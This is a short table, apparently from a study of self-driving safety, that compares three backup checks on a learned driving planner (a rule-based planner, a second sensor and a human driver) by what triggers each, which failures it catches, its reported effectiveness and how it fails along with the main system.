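| Rule-based planner | The plans differ, or the rules predict a collision | Causal confusion and shortcuts in planning | Completed the route in 31 of 182 runs in which UniAD's planner hit a car | Both planners receive the same faulty perception |
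| Different sensor | An obstacle is within stopping distance | Camera patches and obstacles that all camera networks miss | No recall figure for confident failures | The same weather affects both sensors, or the software ignores the obstacle |
| Unprompted human | The driver expects a mistake | All four, if visible in time | Between none and 85% of drivers reacted in time, depending on the experiment | The driver is not watching or misses the same hazard |
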